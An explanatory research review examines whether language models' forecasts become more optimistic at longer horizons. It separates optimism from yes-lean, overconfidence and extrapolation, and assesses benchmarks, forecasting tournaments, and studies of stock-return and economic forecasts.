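# Do language models' forecasts become more optimistic further ahead, and why?

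## What makes a forecast optimistic, and what would it mean for optimism to grow with horizon?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to continue text, and people increasingly use them to make forecasts. A user may ask for the probability that a law will pass or that a start-up will survive, or give a model a software project and ask how long the work will take. All forecasters make errors, so the question is whether language models' errors are mostly too favourable, and whether that imbalance grows the further ahead they forecast.

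Economic forecasts show the pattern. In March 2023 the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, expected the economy to grow by 2.1 per cent in the financial year 2024–25. In March 2024 it expected 1.2 per cent for the same year. Growth was 1.5 per cent, according to its *Forecast evaluation report June 2026* (2026). The forecast made two years ahead was 0.6 of a percentage point too high, and the one made a year ahead was 0.3 too low.

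### Signed error and the optimism slope

The *horizon* of a forecast is the time between the forecast and its outcome. For a task, it is the task's length, in time or in steps. The *signed error* is the forecast minus the outcome with the sign kept, counted as positive when the forecast was too favourable. For growth that means simple subtraction. For inflation or government borrowing, where lower is usually better, the sign has to flip. (The office itself subtracts the forecast from the outcome, so its published differences for growth run the other way.)

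| UK, 2024–25 | Forecast two years ahead | Forecast one year ahead | Outcome | Signed error, two years | Signed error, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 2.1% | 1.2% | 1.5% | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Inflation | 0.6% | 1.6% | 2.4% | +1.7 | +0.8 |
| Borrowing | £85bn | £87bn | £152bn | +£66bn | +£65bn |

The errors come from unrounded figures. In the inflation row, lower inflation counts as better, which is debatable below the Bank of England's 2 per cent target. Between the two-year-ahead and one-year-ahead forecasts, the error in growth changes sign, the error in inflation halves and the error in borrowing hardly changes. These errors don't establish a bias, because all three rows describe a single year. The after-effects of the 2022 energy shock lasted longer than expected that year, and the borrowing forecasts assumed spending plans that the government later raised.

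A forecaster is *optimistic* when its signed error is positive on average, over enough forecasts for luck to average out. By that standard, the stronger British evidence comes from the office's 2025 evaluation, which Reuters cited as showing that the office had overestimated annual growth by an average of 0.7 points when forecasting five years ahead. *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members* explains that psychologists call this kind of optimism absolute, meaning too favourable against an objective standard. The better-known human optimism bias is often comparative, meaning that people rate their own prospects above the average person's.

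Many forecasts concern events that either happen or do not. Write p for the stated probability, y for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), and v for its value, +1 for a good event and −1 for a bad one. The signed error is then

e = v(p − y)

A model that gives a start-up a 70 per cent chance of survival has an error of −0.3 if the firm survives and +0.7 if it fails. Neither error alone is evidence of bias, since a 70 per cent forecast always produces one or the other. Over many events with a true chance t, the average error approaches v(p − t), the quantity of interest, but it does so slowly. When the true chance is near even, a single outcome has a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points, so an average over 400 independent events still has a standard error of 2.5 points, and a bias of five points is only just detectable.

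For durations the error is the logarithm of actual time over forecast time. A job forecast at two hours that takes three has an error of ln(3/2), about +0.41. The logarithm is there because long jobs have more room to overrun. If every job takes half as long again as forecast, a two-hour job finishes one hour late and a twenty-day job ten days late. In hours, the forecaster seems to get far worse with length. The logarithm stays at 0.41 for both, which is the right answer if the question is whether the forecaster's habit has changed. (Psychologists call it the planning fallacy when people underestimate their own work despite knowing that similar work overran.)

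The *optimism slope* is the change in the average signed error for each tenfold increase in horizon:

slope = (E₂ − E₁) / log₁₀(h₂/h₁)

where E₁ is the average error at the shorter horizon h₁ and E₂ the average at the longer horizon h₂. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that scores models' forecasts against later events, reports results at horizons of 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. Suppose a model's average error were +2 points at 7 days and +9 at 180. The horizon has grown about 26-fold, or 1.41 tenfold steps, so the slope is 7/1.41, roughly 5 points per tenfold increase. A model that is ten points too hopeful at every horizon has a slope of zero. One that is eight points too gloomy at a week and two points too gloomy at six months has a positive slope without ever being optimistic.

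The slope is much easier to measure if the model forecasts the same events at both horizons. The outcome y is then the same in both errors and cancels when we subtract them, leaving only the average drift in the forecasts. A forecaster who uses information well should show no predictable drift. News will move individual forecasts up or down, but if forecasts of good events regularly fell as the date approached, the forecaster could have foreseen the fall and started lower.

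Wilson and Sweeny (2024), in *Volatility in Expectations While Awaiting Important News*, cite a meta-analysis of 71 samples in which people's expectations fell as personal feedback came closer. *On Averting Negative Emotion* cites students whose predictions of their grades went from too high to too low as results day approached. But a fall in expectations doesn't by itself show whether the earlier or later forecasts are wrong. The law graduates in Wilson and Sweeny's study put their chance of having passed the bar exam at 67 per cent on average over the wait. Of the 216 who reported a result, 183 (about 85 per cent) had passed, so as a group they were too pessimistic.

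### Yes-lean

A *yes-lean* is a tendency to give too high a probability to whatever event the question names, good or bad. A model with a yes-lean overestimates the chance that a drug trial succeeds and, when asked separately, the chance that it fails.

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues reported signs of a lean towards yes. Twelve models gave an average probability of 57 per cent across 31 questions, of which 14, or 45 per cent, resolved yes. With only 31 outcomes, the share resolving yes has a standard error of about nine points, however many forecasts the models produce. Models can also lean towards no. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Daniel Braun compared questions of the form "do you agree" with the same questions in the form "do you disagree", and in English the models tilted towards "no" in both. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting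 Strategies?* (2024) describes a model that gave low probabilities both to events and to the same events not happening. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that the direction depends on the model. Yes-lean can therefore be positive or negative, and researchers have to measure it for each model.

Simple algebra separates the yes-lean from optimism. If a good event has a true chance of t per cent, and a model adds L points of optimism and A points of yes-lean, the model answers t + L + A when asked whether the event will happen. When asked whether it will fail to happen, the model answers 100 − t − L + A, because optimism lowers the probability of the bad outcome while the yes-lean raises the probability of whatever the question names. With t = 50, L = 10 and A = 5, the answers are 65 and 45.

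Those answers sum to 110. In general the sum is 100 + 2A, because the L terms cancel. The excess over 100 therefore measures the yes-lean and not optimism. Still, *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) builds its optimism score from this sum. Subtracting one answer from the other removes A instead. Half the difference is t + L − 50, which is 10 in the example, but finding L from this requires knowing t. A model with no optimism would give the same 65 and 45 if the true chance were 60.

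The missing number can only come from outcomes. A single outcome does not reveal t, but over many events the average signed error is L + A when the questions name the good result and L − A when they name the bad one. The mean of these two averages is L. A study that asks only about good events (approvals, launches, deals that close) gets L + A and cannot separate L from A.

### Overconfidence, calibration and the Brier score

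*Overconfidence* means stating probabilities more extreme than the results justify, in either direction. Suppose a forecaster gives 95 per cent to good events that happen 80 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent to good events that happen 20 per cent of the time. The signed errors are +15 and −15 points. If there are equal numbers of each, the errors average to zero, so the forecaster is badly overconfident but not optimistic.

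The reverse fault, estimates that are too close to 50 per cent, is a bigger problem because it can look like optimism. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017), which disputes much of the evidence for optimism bias in people, explains how this happens. A probability cannot go below 0 or above 100 per cent, so random error pulls the average estimate towards 50, making rare events seem too likely and common events too unlikely. If a start-up has a 10 per cent chance of success and noise raises the average estimate to 30, the signed error is +20 points. The same estimate for a factory fire with the same true chance gives −20, because a fire is a bad outcome.

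Forecasters have less to go on when an event is far away. If this makes their estimates noisier, a test made up of rare successes will show optimism growing with horizon even if the forecasters are not optimistic. Asking about failure instead does not help. The start-up's true chance of failure is 90 per cent, so if noise lowers the estimate to 70, the error is again 20 points on the hopeful side. The test needs good and bad events that are similarly rare.

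The usual measures of forecasting skill do not show whether errors lean towards optimism or pessimism. One such measure is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the events to which it gives a 70 per cent probability will happen. Suppose a model gives that probability to 100 good events, of which 60 happen, and 100 bad events, of which 80 happen. In total, 140 of the 200 events happen, which is exactly 70 per cent, so calibration is perfect. Yet the model was too optimistic about both groups, because it overestimated the chance of good events by ten percentage points and underestimated the chance of bad events by the same amount.

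The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², and lower is better. It runs from 0 for perfect foresight to 1. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25. Squaring removes the sign of the error, so a 70 per cent forecast for a good event that fails to happen scores 0.49, and so does a 30 per cent forecast for one that does happen. Bias can even improve the score. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* points out that when most questions resolve no, a model that habitually gives low probabilities will do well without any real ability.

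Brier scores that worsen with horizon show that forecasts become less accurate, but not whether the errors are optimistic or pessimistic. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) plotted Brier scores against the time left before each event resolved. Language models and prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, both generally became more accurate as the event approached. We would expect this because more news is available by then, and it could happen whether optimism increases, decreases or stays constant with horizon.

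### Extrapolation

*Extrapolation* is projecting a recent trend forward, whether the trend is good or bad. Extrapolated forecasts of house prices will look optimistic during a boom and pessimistic during a slump.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) measures the habit with artificial series in which a fixed share of each departure from the average carries over into the next period. It uses regressions to estimate the share implied by each model's forecasts at one, two and five steps ahead. In the one-step test, the smaller models' forecasts resembled those of people given the same task.

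Suppose a firm's sales are 10 units above their average, and half of any departure from the average carries over to the next period. The best forecast is 5 above average after one period and 2.5 after two. A forecaster who assumes that 80 per cent carries over predicts 8 and then 6.4, for signed errors of +3 and +3.9. By five periods the error is back to about +3, because both forecasts are returning to the average. If sales had started 10 below average, all of these errors would be negative. A test drawn only from a period of rising sales would therefore show optimism, and would show it growing between one period ahead and two. Only a test that mixes rising and falling series can show whether any optimism remains after accounting for the trend.

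### How a model is made, and where optimism could enter

Developers build a language model in stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. This produces a *base model*, which continues a passage in the style of its sources. *Post-training* is everything after that, and it commonly begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and suitable replies.

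*Preference training* then moves the model towards answers that raters prefer. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes a version in which a separate *reward model* learns from thousands of ranked comparisons to predict which answers people like, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A newer method trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Developers may also reward correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as maths problems. Finally, they can surround the model with software that lets it use tools, plan and work through many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such a system an *agent*.

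Companies publish little about how they carry out these stages for their leading models. In *Olmo 3*, however, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and intermediate versions of a whole model family, so a researcher can ask the base model and each of its successors the same forecasting question. The team deliberately mixed instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning into the later part of the base model's training, so some of what it seems to have learned from internet text may come from the developers.

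Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 human biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. They think the biases probably enter through training, but tests of finished models cannot show which stage of training is responsible. Optimism has three possible sources. Training text may contain more hopeful projections than came true, and a base model would reproduce them. Preference training may reward upbeat answers because raters like them. And an agent planning its own work may add up the steps it can foresee and leave out delays, which accumulate as the task gets longer.

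## Do language models expect good outcomes too often?

Leaving aside how far ahead the forecasts are, the evidence that language models generally expect good outcomes too often is weaker than the headline results suggest. The largest study reports optimism in 14 of 16 models, but its score measures how much they lean towards answering "yes" rather than towards expecting good outcomes. Two narrower kinds of forecast, about individual people and about share prices, provide better evidence, although it comes from two of OpenAI's older models.

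### OptimismBench and its score

For OptimismBench, Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios, ten each on study, business, everyday life, health habits, public policy and work projects. In one, a student has been to most classes and revised for a final exam but is still shaky on some topics. The researchers asked 16 models from eight developers for the probability that the student passes and, in a separate request, for the probability that the student does not. They repeated each request five or ten times.

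The score for a scenario is P(good) − (100 − P(bad)), with both probabilities in per cent. A model's score is the average over the scenarios, and a score above zero counts as optimistic.

| Developer | Scores |
|---|---|
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7-flash +16.6, GLM-4.5-Air +5.0 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3-70B +13.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-mini +13.1, GPT-5.4 +10.0, GPT-OSS-120B +6.3 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large +12.2, Mistral Small +9.6 |
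| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B +11.2, Qwen3-Next-80B +9.6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 +10.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 +6.1, Claude Opus 4.6 −5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 −7.7 |
| Google | Gemini Flash 3 +5.1, Gemini Pro 3.1 +4.2 |

All 16 scores differ from zero by more than chance would explain. Only Anthropic's two larger models score below zero. Chat versions score higher than their base models in some model families and lower in others.

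As a control, the researchers added 15 items that state the odds, such as one about a graduate programme that admits 25 per cent of applicants. Every model scored zero on these items. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the distortion appears only when a model has to estimate the probability itself. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the distortion is optimism. A model can use the stated odds to answer 25 per cent for admission and 75 per cent for rejection, whether its own estimates tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

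The formula is flawed because it rearranges to P(good) + P(bad) − 100, the amount by which the two probabilities together exceed 100 per cent. That excess reflects a tendency to say yes, not optimism. Swapping the two answers leaves the score unchanged, so a model that gives success 80 per cent and failure 30 per cent scores +10, the same as a model that gives success 30 per cent and failure 80 per cent.

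The paper's own worked example has the same problem. GPT-5.4 put the student's chance of passing the exam at 72 per cent and the chance of failing at 20, for a score of −8, which Cho and Koshiyama describe as pessimistic. Most people would read those answers as hopeful, because a 72 per cent chance of passing leaves 28 per cent for failure, not 20. The score is also always zero when a model's two answers add up to 100 per cent, however optimistic they are. If the student's true chance of passing is 50 per cent, a model that answers 70 for passing and 30 for failing is too optimistic by 20 points but still scores zero.

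The score rises just as much when a model exaggerates the probability of only bad outcomes as when it exaggerates that of only good ones, which is what an optimist would do. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave good outcomes an average probability of 49.8 per cent and bad outcomes 56.4 per cent, yet its score of +6.1 counts as optimistic.

Two smaller tests in the paper apply the formula to ratings. In the first, seven models separately rated how strongly they would recommend an action and its alternative. Six had negative scores, from −13 to about −70, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as caution about acting. But a score is negative whenever the two ratings add up to less than 100, so low ratings for the alternative contribute as much as low ratings for the action. In the second test, the models rated the importance of opportunities and risks, and all seven scored between +16 and +42. High ratings for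 the risks would also have raised these scores.

The scores are still useful for measuring yes-lean. Halving each score gives the model's yes-lean, which ranges from +8.3 points for GLM-4.7-flash to −3.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yes-lean also seems to be a stable trait of each model. When the researchers put the scenarios to 17 models in six languages, scores varied 4.7 times as much between models as between languages. Whether the scenario concerned a stranger, the user or the user's friend made a difference of less than two points, so sycophancy is an unlikely explanation.

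### Separating optimism from yes-lean

Cho and Koshiyama also published average answers to the good and bad questions for six models, from a pilot with five runs. These averages let us separate the yes-lean from whatever remains, which is half the difference between the two answers. The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages and do not appear in the paper.

| Model | Average P(good) | Average P(bad) | Published score | Yes-lean | Half the difference |
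|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +6.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | +4.9 | −0.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | +3.1 | −3.3 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | +1.9 | −3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −3.9 | −2.8 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest score of the six, and nearly all of it comes from yes-lean. Without the yes-lean, the model gives good outcomes 50.8 per cent. (The paper's discussion section has slightly different averages for this model, 56.7 and 56.4, which would bring the figure even closer to 50.) Cho and Koshiyama attribute the score to the model inflating both answers, not to optimism, but they still include it among the 14 optimistic models.

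The order of the models also changes. The paper classes Gemini Pro 3.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as optimistic and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as pessimistic. With the yes-lean removed, all three favour the bad outcome, Sonnet least. The range narrows from 21 points across the six published scores to about five in the last column.

Those last figures allow comparisons between models, because all six answered the same scenarios. Gemini Flash 3 is about five points more hopeful than Gemini Pro 3.1. But the figures cannot show whether either model is optimistic, because the scenarios are invented and have no outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama measure every answer from 50, and so describe Sonnet's estimates of bad outcomes as near-accurate, but nobody knows whether half of such students, shops and exercise routines succeed. All six models are pessimistic by 9 to 14 points if 60 per cent succeed, and optimistic by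 6 to 11 points if 40 per cent do.

The researchers leave a comparison with human answers to future work. That comparison would not settle whether the models expect good outcomes too often, since people may also be optimistic about the same scenarios. Comparing the models' forecasts with real outcomes would help more. For instance, a researcher could describe people who have just taken up exercise to the models, ask how likely each person is to keep it up, and then count how many do.

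### Bots in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments provide the actual outcomes that OptimismBench lacks. Since 2024 the forecasting platform Metaculus has compared bots built around language models with a team of ten professional forecasters. The questions concern events that have not yet happened, so the answers cannot have been in the models' training data. In the tournament for the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus found what it called a "positive bias" in the combined forecasts of nine leading bots. When those forecasts were around 29 per cent, the events happened 12 per cent of the time.

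"Positive" here means towards yes. Questions in these tournaments have covered the value of cryptocurrencies, drought in Alabama and whooping cough in New Zealand, and the analysis does not separate good outcomes from bad ones. The result is therefore evidence of a lean towards yes, but provides little evidence of optimism.

Some of the bias may come from staying too close to 50 per cent rather than from leaning towards yes. The bots made few forecasts below 20 per cent and generally stayed closer to 50 than the professionals did. Most Metaculus questions resolve no, so estimates that are too close to 50 will be too high on average. High forecasts can help distinguish the two faults, because leaning towards yes makes them too high, while staying too close to 50 makes them too low. Metaculus described the bots' calibration curve as noticeably below the line of perfect calibration, which suggests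 that they leaned towards yes. In its next analysis, however, Metaculus described the same bots as underconfident, which suggests that they stayed too close to 50. Both faults probably contributed.

The bots' answers to related questions were also inconsistent. Metaculus asked whether the total value of cryptocurrencies would exceed $1.5 trillion on a certain date, whether it would exceed $2 trillion, and whether it would fall between the two. The last two probabilities should add up to the first. On average, they added up to 1.24 times the first for the bots and 1.02 times for the professionals.

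A yes-lean would produce this excess, because it raises two probabilities on one side of the sum and only one on the other. But so would estimates that are too close to 50. If the true probabilities are 50, 25 and 25 per cent, a forecaster who moves each of them halfway to 50 will answer 50, 37.5 and 37.5, and the last two will sum to 75 instead of 50. OptimismBench's pairs avoid this problem, since moving 80 and 20 halfway to 50 gives 65 and 35, which still sum to 100. Cho and Koshiyama's results are therefore clearer evidence of a yes-lean specifically.

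The bias looked easy to correct. Metaculus suggested adjusting the bots' forecasts after they were made, so that 30 per cent would become 20. Metaculus found that the best of 44 bots in the following quarter was already well calibrated. Its developer, Phil Godzin, had told the models in the prompt that 35 per cent of Metaculus questions resolve yes and that their past forecasts had been overconfident. He also had them forecast related questions together. We can't tell from the tournament which of these steps helped. The bot still did worse than the professionals because it was worse at telling which events would happen. Its forecasts averaged 26 percentage points higher for events that happened than for events that did not, compared with 44 points for the professionals.

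A base rate in the prompt helps only if it fits the questions. Metaculus reported that 20 per cent of the yes-or-no questions in the tournament for the second quarter of 2025 resolved yes. In spring 2026 the share was 33 per cent. A bot whose forecasts averaged 35 per cent in both tournaments would have overestimated the share of yes outcomes by 15 percentage points in the first and only 2 in the second.

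Evidence about calibration since 2024 is thin. Metaculus (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses, reports the effect of recalibrating the bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 with Platt scaling, which uses past results to estimate how far to shift forecasts up or down and how far to move them towards or away from 50%. Recalibration improved the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, so the bots were still miscalibrated. The synthesis doesn't report the direction of the shift. Forecasts that are all too high or all too low by b add b² to the Brier score, so the gain could reflect a lean of up to about 13 percentage points. It could also reflect no lean at all, but forecasts that were too close to 50% or too far from it.

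By spring 2026 the bots had almost caught up with the professionals. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the team of ten top bots trailed by 1.25 points on 99 shared questions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. A year earlier the gap had been 20.03 points. The score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability for it.

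The spring analysis includes no calibration curve, and a narrow gap does not rule out a yes-lean. Suppose the professionals correctly put an event at 30 per cent and the bots put it at 40. The bots' expected loss is

100 × [0.3 ln(0.4/0.3) + 0.7 ln(0.6/0.7)] ≈ −2.2 points

On the 63 yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament, Metaculus found that the bots scored 2.51 points lower than the professionals. The bots could therefore still lean toward yes by ten percentage points if they matched the professionals in everything else.

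Even a full calibration curve would describe the bots as their developers built them, not the underlying language models. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly and that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. For most questions, this pushes the forecast towards "no".

### Forecasts about people

Liu and Kirshner (2024), in *The Futures Too Bright*, tested more directly for optimism in GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They found that its forecasts about individual people were too positive. The bias shrank when they kept the data and conditions the same but reworded the task so that the outcome no longer belonged to a person.

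Only the description changed between the two versions, so a tendency to answer yes or a habit of projecting trends should have affected both about equally, and neither easily explains the difference. Based on further variations of the experiment, Liu and Kirshner attributed at least part of the bias to the qualitative information in the prompt, which GPT-4 could use to construct a favourable story. People who ask a chatbot about a student or a colleague tend to supply this kind of information.

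In a related test in OptimismBench, Cho and Koshiyama added one favourable or unfavourable sentence to their scenarios, for example that a start-up's founder had ten years' experience in the industry, or had never run a start-up. With GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a favourable sentence raised the estimate by 13 to 15 points and an unfavourable one lowered it by 7 to 10. If the sentences were equally strong evidence, the models gave too much weight to good news or too little to bad, but nobody measured how strong they were. Ten years' experience may be more informative than never having run a start-up, which must be true of many founders.

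Liu and Kirshner tested only one model in their short conference paper, and OpenAI has long since replaced it. Their results are a good reason to test newer models in the same way, but we can't infer from them how those models behave.

### Forecasts of stock returns

Stock returns provide many known outcomes, and higher returns are clearly better for shareholders. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, picked 50 months at random between 1926 and 2023, and for each month ten companies ranging from very small to very large. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o between five and ten years of each company's monthly returns, without the company's name, and asked it to forecast the next month's return. They also asked for a low figure that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.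 Of the 500 requests, 485 produced usable forecasts.

GPT-4o forecast that stocks would gain an average of 2.0 per cent over the following month. They gained 1.12 per cent, so its forecasts were about 0.9 of a percentage point too high on average. The forecasts were also higher than the stocks' past gains in the data it received, which averaged 1.38 per cent a month. Over a year, 2.0 per cent a month compounds to 27 per cent, and 1.12 per cent a month compounds to 14 per cent.

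Monthly returns vary so much that, with 485 forecasts, the gap between forecast and outcome could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The gap between the forecasts and the historical average is too large to be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper, by Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), used 10,000 stock-months and found similar averages: a forecast of 2.2 per cent, a historical average of 1.4 per cent and an outcome of 1.15 per cent. In that larger sample, the gap between forecast and outcome was also much too large to be due to chance.

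A tendency to answer yes can't explain these results, because the question doesn't ask whether an event will happen. Extrapolation may explain part of them. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o rank ten stocks by their expected return in the coming week, in 1,283 contests that people had previously entered. Its rankings relied heavily on the latest week's returns. Real returns tended to reverse, so the stocks it ranked higher tended, if anything, to do worse.

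Extrapolation alone would make forecasts too high after good months and too low after bad ones. But fewer than 1 per cent of GPT-4o's monthly forecasts were below zero. A model that projects gains forward and turns projected losses into small gains will be too optimistic on average. This doesn't explain why the median forecast was also higher than the median historical average, because a floor at zero raises only the lowest forecasts and doesn't change a positive median.

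However, GPT-4o underestimated the largest gains. Returns exceeded its high figure 19.3 per cent of the time, when the correct rate was 10 per cent. They fell below its low figure 11.4 per cent of the time, which is close to correct. Occasional very large gains in individual stocks pull the average return above the return in a typical month. Overlooking these gains should make a forecast of the average too low, yet GPT-4o's was too high. The 2.0 per cent forecast was probably for a typical month, and it is even further from the typical return than from the average.

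Overall, 69.3 per cent of returns fell between the low and high figures, a range that should have contained 80 per cent. Ranges taken directly from the historical data would have contained 78 per cent. In the larger 2024 sample, Chen and colleagues found a much smaller shortfall, 76.9 per cent against 79.0. In both samples, the model did far better than the finance chiefs in an older survey they cite, whose stock market ranges contained the actual return only 36 per cent of the time.

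Chen and colleagues then tried to remove the optimism by changing the prompt. They told the model to think step by step, to apply a suitable statistical model or to avoid human biases. They also gave it guidance based on research into how people misjudge returns. The forecasts remained between 0.56 and 0.87 of a point above the historical average, compared with about 0.6 under the original prompt. People become less optimistic when asked how likely returns are to fall within each of several ranges, but GPT-4o did not.

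Prompting worked better against extrapolation. In a separate task about the direction of the whole stock market, adding a summary of research on investors' tendency to extrapolate reduced the weight given to the latest month's return by about a third. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, a summary of a talk that Green gave in January 2026, suggests that because the biases persist, properly fixing them would require changing the models themselves, for instance through further training.

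A user who knew the size of the error could also subtract it, much as Metaculus proposed for the bots. That would work only if the error stayed the same, and here it depended on how the data looked. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-4o a bar chart of the past year's returns, its forecasts were again above the historical average. When they showed it a line chart of prices over the same year, its forecasts were significantly below. The difference was 1.76 points a month, almost three times the original gap between the forecasts and the historical average. (People in an earlier experiment reacted the other way, and were more hopeful after seeing price charts.)

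If GPT-4o generally expected shares to do well, that should have raised its forecasts with both charts. Its optimism therefore seems to be partly a reaction to one way of presenting the data. Other models may not show the same optimism. The researchers found similar extrapolation in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but collected forecasts of monthly returns only from GPT-4o.

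In another test, Chen and colleagues kept the historical data the same but asked GPT-4o for the average monthly return over the next ten years instead of the return next month. Its average answer rose from 2.0 to 4.11 per cent a month, which compounds to about 62 per cent a year.

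## Does the error grow more favourable as forecasts of events reach further ahead?

No published study appears to have measured how the optimism of language models' forecasts of events changes with horizon. This requires forecasts at several horizons, actual outcomes to compare them with, and a way to classify outcomes as good or bad. Cho and Koshiyama classified outcomes this way, but they invented their scenarios, so the forecasts can't be checked against real outcomes. Studies that compare horizons rarely classify outcomes as good or bad, and many report only the size of the error, not its direction.

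The closest evidence comes from GPT-4o's stock forecasts. If shares keep gaining what they gained in the months tested, its error grows from 0.9 percentage points a month in forecasts for the next month to 3 points a month in forecasts for the next ten years, or about one point for each tenfold increase in horizon. That is a large effect, but it comes from one older model and one change to the question.

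There is better evidence for two other claims: that forecasts become less accurate as they reach further ahead, and that they extrapolate more strongly. Both could be true of a forecaster whose errors are no more favourable at five years than at five days.

### Accuracy

Prophet Arena, the benchmark behind *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, has models forecast the same events repeatedly as the events approach. The events come from the prediction market Kalshi, and 1,367 of them had resolved by October 2025. Several leading models were more accurate than the market when an event was still far off. The market became more accurate than those models close to the event, which the researchers attribute to traders absorbing late news faster.

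Questions get easier as news arrives, so the researchers compared each model with the market at the same moment and excluded forecasts made in the last three hours from their main results. Neither step shows whether the errors were optimistic. About 76 per cent of the events were sports, where one side's win is the other's loss, so most questions have no good outcome to be optimistic about.

*LEAP* (2026), which proposes a new forecasting method, also found that forecasting gets harder as the gap between evidence and outcome lengthens. The new method's lead over a baseline grew with that gap. The baseline tended to concentrate its probability on one option and was sharply overconfident when that option turned out to be wrong. That option could be a good or a bad outcome, so the overconfidence was not necessarily optimism.

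Even whether accuracy falls further ahead depends on how one groups the forecasts. In human data, the writer niplav found that early forecasts were less accurate than late ones, but that long-lived questions drew slightly more accurate forecasts than short-lived ones. People probably write different kinds of question about next week than about the next decade, so a fair comparison has to hold the question fixed and vary only the horizon.

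Economic surveys do this, because they ask about the same few quantities every quarter. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o forecast inflation, growth and unemployment for 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. They prompted it with 2,368 different descriptions of economists and took the median forecast. GPT-4o was about as accurate as the human panel.

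The researchers scored accuracy by the absolute error, which ignores direction. The exercise also contains little independent evidence, because the 2,368 imaginary economists hardly disagreed. Their long-run inflation forecasts had a typical standard deviation of 0.009 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the human panel, so each round in effect supplies one forecast. Only six rounds, from 2024 and the first half of 2025, came after the end of GPT-4o's training data, so only in those can we rule out that the model remembered the answer. When the paper appeared in November 2025, 2024 was the only year forecast in those rounds that was already over. Those rounds could therefore test only forecasts of the current year, the shortest horizon in the survey.

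### Extrapolation in artificial series

*Behavioral Economics of AI* provides the clearest evidence that models extrapolate more when they forecast further ahead. It showed models a chart of 40 past values of a random series and asked for forecasts, then added the next value and asked again, for five rounds. The models forecast one and two steps ahead in one experiment, and one and five steps ahead in another. The series varied around zero. The paper generated 100 of them at each of six levels of *persistence*, the share of each value that carries over to the next step, ranging from 0 to 1.

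If the current value is x and the persistence is ρ, the best forecast s steps ahead is ρˢx. The researchers fitted a line relating each model's forecasts to the current value. The slope of that line estimates the ρˢ implied by the forecasts, and its s-th root is the *perceived persistence*. A forecaster who extrapolates too much has a perceived persistence above the true one.

The larger models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were nearly rational when forecasting one step ahead, with perceived persistence close to the actual persistence of the series. Their perceived persistence was significantly too high when they forecast five steps ahead, most of all for series with little actual persistence. People given the same task also do worse at the longer horizon.

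The researchers leave the cause open. One possibility is that a model forecasting five steps ahead adjusts for the series' return to its average only once, instead of once for each step. With a persistence of 0.5, the gap between the series and its average should halve at each step, leaving about 3 per cent of it after five. A model that halved the gap only once in both forecasts would be correct one step ahead, but would still predict half the gap five steps ahead. Its perceived persistence would be 0.5 at one step and 0.87 at five.

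Alternatively, the models may make the same small mistake at every horizon, and the root magnifies it. The table shows the effect of a forecaster's slope always being 0.05 too high.

| True persistence | Steps ahead | Correct slope | Forecaster's slope | Perceived persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.850 | 0.85 |
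| 0.8 | 5 | 0.328 | 0.378 | 0.82 |

Typical values in the low-persistence series were around 20, so this forecaster would be wrong by about one unit at both horizons. Yet the measured bias rises from 0.05 to 0.35, and only where the true persistence is low, which resembles the published pattern. Checking the slopes before taking the root would show which explanation is right.

The models' forecasts got worse when the prompt gave the formula for the series and its persistence. The larger models became biased even one step ahead, although the same information makes no difference to people's forecasts.

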